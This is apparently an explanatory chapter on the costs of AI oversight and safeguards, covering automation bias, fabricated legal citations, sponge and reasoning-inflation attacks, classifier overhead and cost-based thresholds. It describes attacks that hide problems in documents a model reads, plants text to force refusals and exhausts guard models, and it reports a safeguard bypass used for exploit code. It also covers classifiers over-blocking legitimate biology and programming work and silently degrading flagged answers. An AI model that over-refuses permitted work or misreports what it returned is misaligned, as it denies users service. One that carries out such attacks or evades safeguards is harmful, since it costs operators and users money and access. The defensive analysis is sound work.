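Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version. Staff would therefore assess roughly four to eight flagged patients for each sepsis case found, instead of seven to 14.

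Responding to every alert would still be a heavy workload, because staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that will begin within 12 hours. The threshold that caught 60% of cases also varied from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many more patients or get many more false alarms. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model.

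### Wrong advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors, who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

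Those doctors scored 14.0 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after statistical adjustment, than the doctors who had correct advice on all six cases. They also named the right diagnosis first 18.3 points less often. If the whole difference in reasoning came from the three altered cases, the difference on those cases was about 28 points. Part of the gap reflects the help the other doctors got from correct advice, so the trial doesn't show how much worse the misled doctors did than they would have done alone.

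In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer dermatology questions unaided, then again after seeing the answer and sources from CORA, a language-model system that searches medical texts. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but the published counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the same 736 decisions.

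| Doctor's final answer | CORA was right | CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 577 | 31 |
| Wrong | 67 | 61 |

The doctors ended up right in only 31 of the 92 decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 of the 644 where it was right. If e is the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that reviewers correct and d the share of right outputs that they replace with wrong ones, then

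error rate after review = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × d

Here 12.5% of outputs are wrong before review. Reviewers correct 34% of those but spoil 10.4% of the right ones, which leaves 17.4% wrong. Review becomes harder to justify as the model improves. If only 2% of outputs are wrong and reviewers correct half of them, review adds more errors than it removes once reviewers spoil more than about 1% of the right ones.

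These doctors had no patient to examine, so they lacked the extra knowledge that is the best reason for having a reviewer. But *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two other trials with similar results, in which doctors working with a language model did not automatically do better than the model alone.

Evidence from practice is less clear. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment and those of doctors who didn't. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying the assessment, but it doesn't show how many would have noticed a serious error.

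### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers already work under the safeguards that supporters of human review ask for. They are trained, they sign what they file, judges can fine them, and they can look up a citation in minutes. Yet courts have had to deal with many more filings that cite made-up decisions since *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which a lawyer relied on decisions invented by ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, lists court decisions about such filings. It contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the US, according to the company Vaquill.

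The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly. It includes people who represent themselves and, as Charlotin notes, some cases where the use of AI was alleged but not confirmed. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. Still, the database shows that people often skip even an easy check despite the threat of a penalty.

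Software can do part of this check by looking up each citation before anyone files the document. Charlotin has built such a checker. A real case can still be irrelevant or contradict the filing, so somebody has to read it. Output from specialist research tools needs checking too. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study in which these tools produced false output 17% to 33% of the time.

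### What a reviewer can inspect

An engineer can judge a pump's failure score only by other evidence, such as a second sensor. An AI-written paragraph about the same pump gives her more to check, such as a date or a part number, but also more reasons to believe it. In Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors who had started with the right answer resisted 23 of 25 wrong answers from CORA when they thought none of its sources supported the answer, but only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. The difference is large, although both groups are small.

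Written reasoning, like a source, can make people more likely to follow wrong outputs. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found this effect with suggestions about tutoring, while highlighting the relevant passages made no clear difference. The effect varies by task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering law-school admission questions recovered from AI errors best when they saw explanations from a language model. The explanations may have helped because readers could check them against the text. On another task, RAVEN, people recovered worst with these explanations, although that difference could have been due to chance.

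### Designs that help reviewers

Having people decide before they see the output gives them their own answer to compare with it, but this isn't enough by itself. Doctors in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still gave up 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong. Withholding the AI's answer may work better. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers adopted its suggestion 61% of the time when it was wrong. Those who answered smaller parts of the question without seeing the model's answers showed no such over-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) similarly found no significant harm from wrong AI assistance when raters saw no verdict. A hiring tool could therefore show a recruiter the relevant passages of a résumé without the score.

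Showing people the AI's uncertainty has had mixed results. In the same study, a verdict with a confidence level made raters significantly less accurate when the AI was wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested a more elaborate warning in a randomised trial with 72 doctors, who diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. One group also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The signal may work less well on errors that all the models share, which are harder to imitate in a trial.

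A system can also pass only its uncertain cases to a person, as the pump model does when it abstains, but then nobody sees the cases where it is confidently wrong. A random sample can include those cases. For example, a firm could pick 150 rejected applicants at random and have recruiters assess them in full without seeing the model's decision. If 2% of rejections are wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of containing at least one wrong rejection. The firm should also compare selection rates across groups, because the bias in Wilson and colleagues' experiment would not show up in any single applicant's file.

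Reducing the number of alerts leaves more time for each. Wong and colleagues simulated silencing a patient's further alerts for eight hours after the first, which cut the total substantially. Most of the remaining alerts were still false, and the study didn't measure whether staff responded to them better. Raising the alert threshold would remove more false alerts but also miss more patients. An assistant that asks its user to approve every email also makes too many requests.

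Planting known errors measures how vigilant reviewers are. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of bags. A law firm could put 60 invented citations into drafts over several months, and remove any that reviewers missed before filing. If the reviewers find 45, their catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 63% to 84%. If they also find 30 genuine errors in the same period, the firm can estimate the total:

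genuine errors = errors found / catch rate = 30 / 0.75 = 40

About ten genuine errors have therefore got through. This estimate is reliable only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the genuine ones, so the firm should copy the planted errors from past mistakes.

### Can a rule requiring oversight do harm?

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argued in 2022 that people mostly can't do what human oversight rules require of them. As a result, he wrote, the rules give a false sense of security and legitimise systems that agencies shouldn't be using. They also shift the blame from the agency that bought a flawed system, and the company that sold it, to the employee who failed to correct it.

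One reply is that oversight can be tested like any other control. If reviewers catch too few planted errors, an organisation can change the design, give them more time or stop using the model for that decision. Green would accept much of this, because he wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. His criticism applies to rules that require only that a person be present. Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't set the share of errors an overseer should catch. EU Policy Lab recommends continuously monitoring the decisions people make with AI, which would at least show when oversight is failing.

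Testing also helps determine who is to blame for a missed error. Suppose a recruiter has one minute per résumé and approves an AI's wrong rejection. If the firm has tested its recruiters with planted errors at that pace and they usually missed them, it can't reasonably claim that she was careless.

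## What do controls cost in availability and usefulness?

If recruiters spend five minutes on each résumé instead of one, they may catch more wrong rejections, but the work takes five times as long. Other controls also reduce availability, speed or accuracy, and people disagree about how much of these to give up for confidentiality and integrity. Availability is one of the three properties that security should protect, so an overly strict safeguard can do the same damage as an attack. Anthropic set the classifiers on its Claude Fable 5 model to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. Programmers and biologists with legitimate work complained that they were paying for a model they often couldn't use.

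### Inputs that make a model work harder

A classic denial-of-service attack overwhelms a system with requests. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that need far fewer requests because each one makes the model do much more work than usual. Limiting the number or size of requests may not stop these attacks.

The plant's logistic regression is safe from this because it does the same few multiplications for every pump. Larger predictive models often save computing on easy inputs, and an attacker can remove that saving. Some chips, for example, skip multiplications by zero. In 2021 researchers introduced "sponge examples", inputs that increase a model's computing time and energy use, partly by leaving few zeros to skip. *Inducing Overthink* (2026) reports that sponge examples slowed a real translation service by a factor of up to 6,000.

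Object detectors have a different weakness, in how they remove duplicates. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, then compares them to find the duplicates. Comparing every pair takes 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes but about 50 million for 10,000. Gu and colleagues point out that a limit on the number of boxes has to come before this step to reduce the work. One common detector applies its limit afterwards, which only shortens the output.

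Another way to save computing is to run a small model on a local device and send only uncertain cases to a larger one in the cloud. In an attack called GateDrain, slightly altered images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9% without any extra requests. In a simulation of a service near capacity, the 99th-percentile response time for ordinary users rose about tenfold.

A plant can also overload its own system with uncontrolled model updates, which NIST warns about. Suppose the plant retrains its pump model whenever accuracy falls below 90%. If a broken sensor has corrupted the new records, the retrained model will also fail the check, and the software will start retraining again. To prevent overload, the plant can run retraining on a separate computer, allow one attempt a day, and alert an engineer after two failures while the old model stays in service.

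### Longer reasoning and larger bills

The cost of running a language model depends heavily on how many tokens it generates. Many recent models also generate reasoning tokens, intermediate steps that users often can't see. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) hid irrelevant problems in material that a model reads, such as web pages and code files. The model worked on these problems before answering the user's question.

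| System and task | Normal reasoning tokens | Under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1, factual questions | 160 | 7,440 | 46 times |
| GPT-5, factual questions | 560 | 15,500 | 27.7 times |
| OpenCode with Kimi K2.6, programming | 722 | 9,175 | 12.7 times |
| Codex with GPT-5.4, programming | 186 | 795 | 4.3 times |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, programming | 225 | 622 | 2.8 times |

Accuracy didn't fall in any of these five cases, so a user might notice only a delay. The attack was easier to notice in the GPT-5 case, where a score for keeping to the user's question fell from 100% to 90% because some answers included material from the hidden problem. In other cases accuracy sometimes fell, for example from 90% to 80% for DeepSeek-R1 under the strongest attack. The programming figures are each agent's largest increase across three hiding places, and the smallest for Claude Code was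 only 1.1 times.

If an attacker can raise a 500-token answer to 20,000 tokens, the cost to the operator is

equivalent normal requests = attack requests × (20,000 / 500)

A thousand such requests therefore produce as much output as 40,000 normal ones. At $50 per million output tokens, Fable 5's price according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026), they cost $1,000, compared with $25 for a thousand normal requests. An output of 20,000 tokens per request is realistic for a reasoning model, since an attack called ReasoningBomb averaged 18,759.

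### Limits on tokens, time and spending

An operator could try to detect these requests, but ReasoningBomb got past three detectors more than 98% of the time. A hard limit on tokens works even if the operator doesn't detect the attack. Telling the model to reason briefly is much weaker, because the model may not follow the instruction.

| Limit | What it prevents | How an attacker can still do damage |
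|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | One extremely long answer | Sending many requests |
| Time per task | An agent that never finishes | Starting many short tasks |
| Requests running at once | One account occupying the whole service | Using several accounts |
| Spending per user per day | A large bill from one account | Using up somebody else's allowance |

The limits have to cover the whole task as well as each step. Gu and colleagues describe an attack that led agents through long chains of tool calls and multiplied the cost of a query by up to 658. An agent that makes 50 calls of 2,000 tokens each stays within a limit of 2,000 per call but generates 100,000 in total.

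Suppose a company gives each employee $2 a day to use its assistant. Ignoring the cost of input, that buys 40,000 output tokens at the Fable 5 price, which is normally enough for 80 answers. If someone has planted a reasoning trap in the parental leave policy, two questions about the policy could use up the whole allowance. A limit of 2,000 tokens per request would leave the employee at least 20 questions, but the model might reach the limit while still working on the trap and never answer the question. The limits protect the company's money better than the employee's access. The operator could also check the logs for documents that keep appearing in unusually expensive requests and remove them from the search index.

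Limits also affect honest users. A lawyer comparing two long contracts may need 20,000 tokens. The company could allow that for certain tasks, or ask her to approve the extra cost before the model continues.

### What protection costs

Sharma and colleagues found that the first Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's screening system for weapons questions, added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. Cunningham and colleagues later compared the computing needed for each of four versions with that for a pair of classifiers of the older type.

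| System | Computing for screening, compared with the older type | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system would add less than 1% to the model's own computing, assuming the older classifiers still added about 24%. Its refusal rate is 0.050%. The paper compares this with the original 0.38%, but the 0.073% in the table is a fairer baseline. The final system refuses slightly more than the two-stage version but uses an eighth of the computing.

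A refusal rate of 0.05% is low enough for most users to ignore, but it is an average over all subjects, and the rate in one subject can be much higher. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. When its classifier blocks a request, the service normally passes the request to a less capable model, which is called a fallback. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten policy and a retrained classifier cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own tests. Fallbacks remain for virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic says the model still isn't usable for professional biology research.

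Anthropic argues that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while it improved the classifier. That is a good argument for people who don't work in biology. It would be stronger if Anthropic published the false-refusal rate for each field, because the 85% reduction doesn't show how many legitimate requests the classifier still blocks.

Privacy costs accuracy instead of access, as it did for VaultGemma, and the cost depends on how much data there is. If an organisation publishes the share of its n records that have some property, differential privacy adds an average error of about

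1 / (n × ε)

Differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small organisations. At ε = 1, the error is 0.02 percentage points for a hospital with 5,000 patients but 2 points for a clinic with 50. At the stricter setting of ε = 0.1, the clinic's error rises to 20 points, which makes the figure useless.

Restrictive system designs reduce the number of tasks an assistant completes. CaMeL, which separates planning from reading untrusted text, lowered completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points in one test on professional work. If a firm's assistant handles 1,000 tasks a month and each completed task saves an employee ten minutes, a drop of that size would lose 36 hours a month, or about £13,000 a year at £30 an hour. CaMeL would be worth that cost if it prevented, for example, a one-in-ten yearly chance of a leak costing more than £130,000. The firm could lower the cost by using CaMeL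 only for tasks that involve outside material.

### Using a safeguard to deny service

Attackers can also set off a safeguard on purpose. Anthropic says on a support page that its checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web results, so content that the user didn't type can trigger a block. Checking all of this content is necessary to catch hidden instructions, but it also means that an attacker could plant text in a shared document to make the assistant refuse every question about that document. The operator can reduce the damage by setting aside the suspicious passage and answering from the rest. The operator also shouldn't count such flags towards a ban on the employee who asked.

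Attackers can exhaust a screening model's computing capacity. Gu and colleagues report attacks that made language-model guards produce long reasoning, which increased their token use by 13 to 63 times. One document could slow every agent that shared the guard. Two-stage screening has a similar weakness. Anthropic's probe normally sends 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, so an attacker who could make all traffic look suspicious would multiply that classifier's load by about 18.

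The operator has to decide in advance what the software does when a guard doesn't respond in time. An attacker who stalls the guard can shut down the service if the software blocks everything, or disable the safeguard if it lets everything through. A company assistant could instead keep answering from approved documents but stop sending emails until the guard recovers.

False alarms can overload reviewers too. Five reviewers who each check 30 flags an hour can handle 1,200 in an eight-hour day. If an attacker raises the number of flags from 900 to 1,500 a day, the backlog grows by 300 a day. After ten days, a new flag waits two and a half days for review. Limiting how many flags from one source enter the main queue keeps a single attacker from delaying the review of everyone else's flags. Reviewers can also take the most dangerous cases first.

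### When the supplier withdraws the model

A firm that rents a language model can lose access to it without being attacked. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported the suspension the next day.

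The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote exploit code. Anthropic says that less capable models could do the same, which suggests that the suspension protected little, but the company had a strong interest in that conclusion. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

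A 19-day outage reduces a year's availability to 94.8%, while a promise of 99.9% allows less than nine hours of downtime a year. Few firms can have depended on a model that was three days old, and the order didn't cover Anthropic's older models. A similar order against a widely used model would do far more damage.

The model that returned was also less available than before. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged more harmless programming requests. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reported that the benchmark group BridgeMind said the model's debugging score fell from 86.2 to 25.9 and blamed fallbacks to an older model. Nobody has independently verified that result. Anthropic also limited how much subscribers could use the model and planned to charge extra for it after a week, then postponed the charge by a few days.

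Fallbacks can mislead a firm that doesn't know about them. Tech Jack Solutions reports that Fable 5's safeguards at first silently degraded answers to flagged requests, and that Anthropic reversed this policy on 11 June. Flagged requests then went visibly to Claude Opus 4.8, and programs received a machine-readable reason for the refusal. A firm should record which model gave each answer, because its own tests of accuracy and security may not apply to the substitute. The same problem arises when a supplier retires a model, though the firm usually gets some notice.

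The plant's pump model is much less exposed. It is a small file that runs on an ordinary computer, so no supplier can suspend, replace or reprice it. The plant has to maintain the computer itself, but a spare is cheap. If each of two computers works 99% of the time and their failures are independent, at least one works 99.99% of the time. A power cut would stop both, so the spare needs its own power supply.

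A firm could also run an open language model on its own computers as a backup for the hosted one. The backup would need suitable hardware, its own screening and regular tests. Otherwise, the firm might discover the backup's weaknesses only during an outage.

### Setting a threshold from the costs

An operator can compare a safeguard's costs with its benefits by estimating two amounts: the cost of a miss, M, and the cost of a false block, F. If a request has probability p of being harmful, allowing it costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is cheaper when

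p > F / (F + M)

This requires scores that work as probabilities, so that about 5% of requests with a score of 5% are harmful. Classifier scores often don't work this way, and attackers try to lower them, so it is safer to count errors at several settings in a realistic test that includes adaptive attacks.

For example, an assistant might send 10,000 emails a month to people outside the firm, and five of those emails would leak confidential files. A false block costs £4, because an employee has to send the email by hand, and a leak costs £2,000. The formula therefore gives a threshold of 0.2%. The table shows possible results from testing three settings.

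| Setting | Leaks missed | Harmless emails blocked | Cost if a leak costs £2,000 | Cost if a leak costs £50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0 | 2,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Medium | 1 | 300 | £3,200 | £1,250 |
| Loose | 3 | 40 | £6,160 | £310 |

When a leak costs £2,000, the medium setting is cheapest. If the firm removes the assistant's access to its most sensitive files, so that a leak costs only £50, the loose setting becomes cheapest and employees get 260 more emails through each month. Restricting permissions can therefore make screening less intrusive.

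The method works poorly for extreme harm. If a false block costs 10 cents and a miss could cost $1 billion, the threshold for blocking is a one in 10 billion chance of harm, and no test can measure a probability that small. The provider therefore has to block the whole subject, as Anthropic first did with biology, or make exceptions for users it has checked. Sending requests that would otherwise be blocked to a weaker model also helps, because a poorer answer is usually more useful to the user than a refusal.

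For the pump model, a false alarm wastes a £500 visit. If a breakdown costs £5,000 and a visit would prevent it, a miss costs the difference, £4,500. The threshold is

500 / (500 + 4,500) = 10%

The plant's threshold of 70% would be right only if a breakdown cost about £714. For a pump whose failure stops the production line and costs £50,000, the threshold should be 1%.

A lower threshold produces more work orders than the team can carry out. The team can make seven visits a day in response to the model's warnings, so the plant should start with the pumps that have the highest expected loss (the chance of failure times the cost of a breakdown). If the eighth pump on the list has a 38% chance of failure and a breakdown would cost £5,000, an extra visit would save £1,900 on average and cost £500. The plant should then pay for more maintenance instead of raising the threshold.
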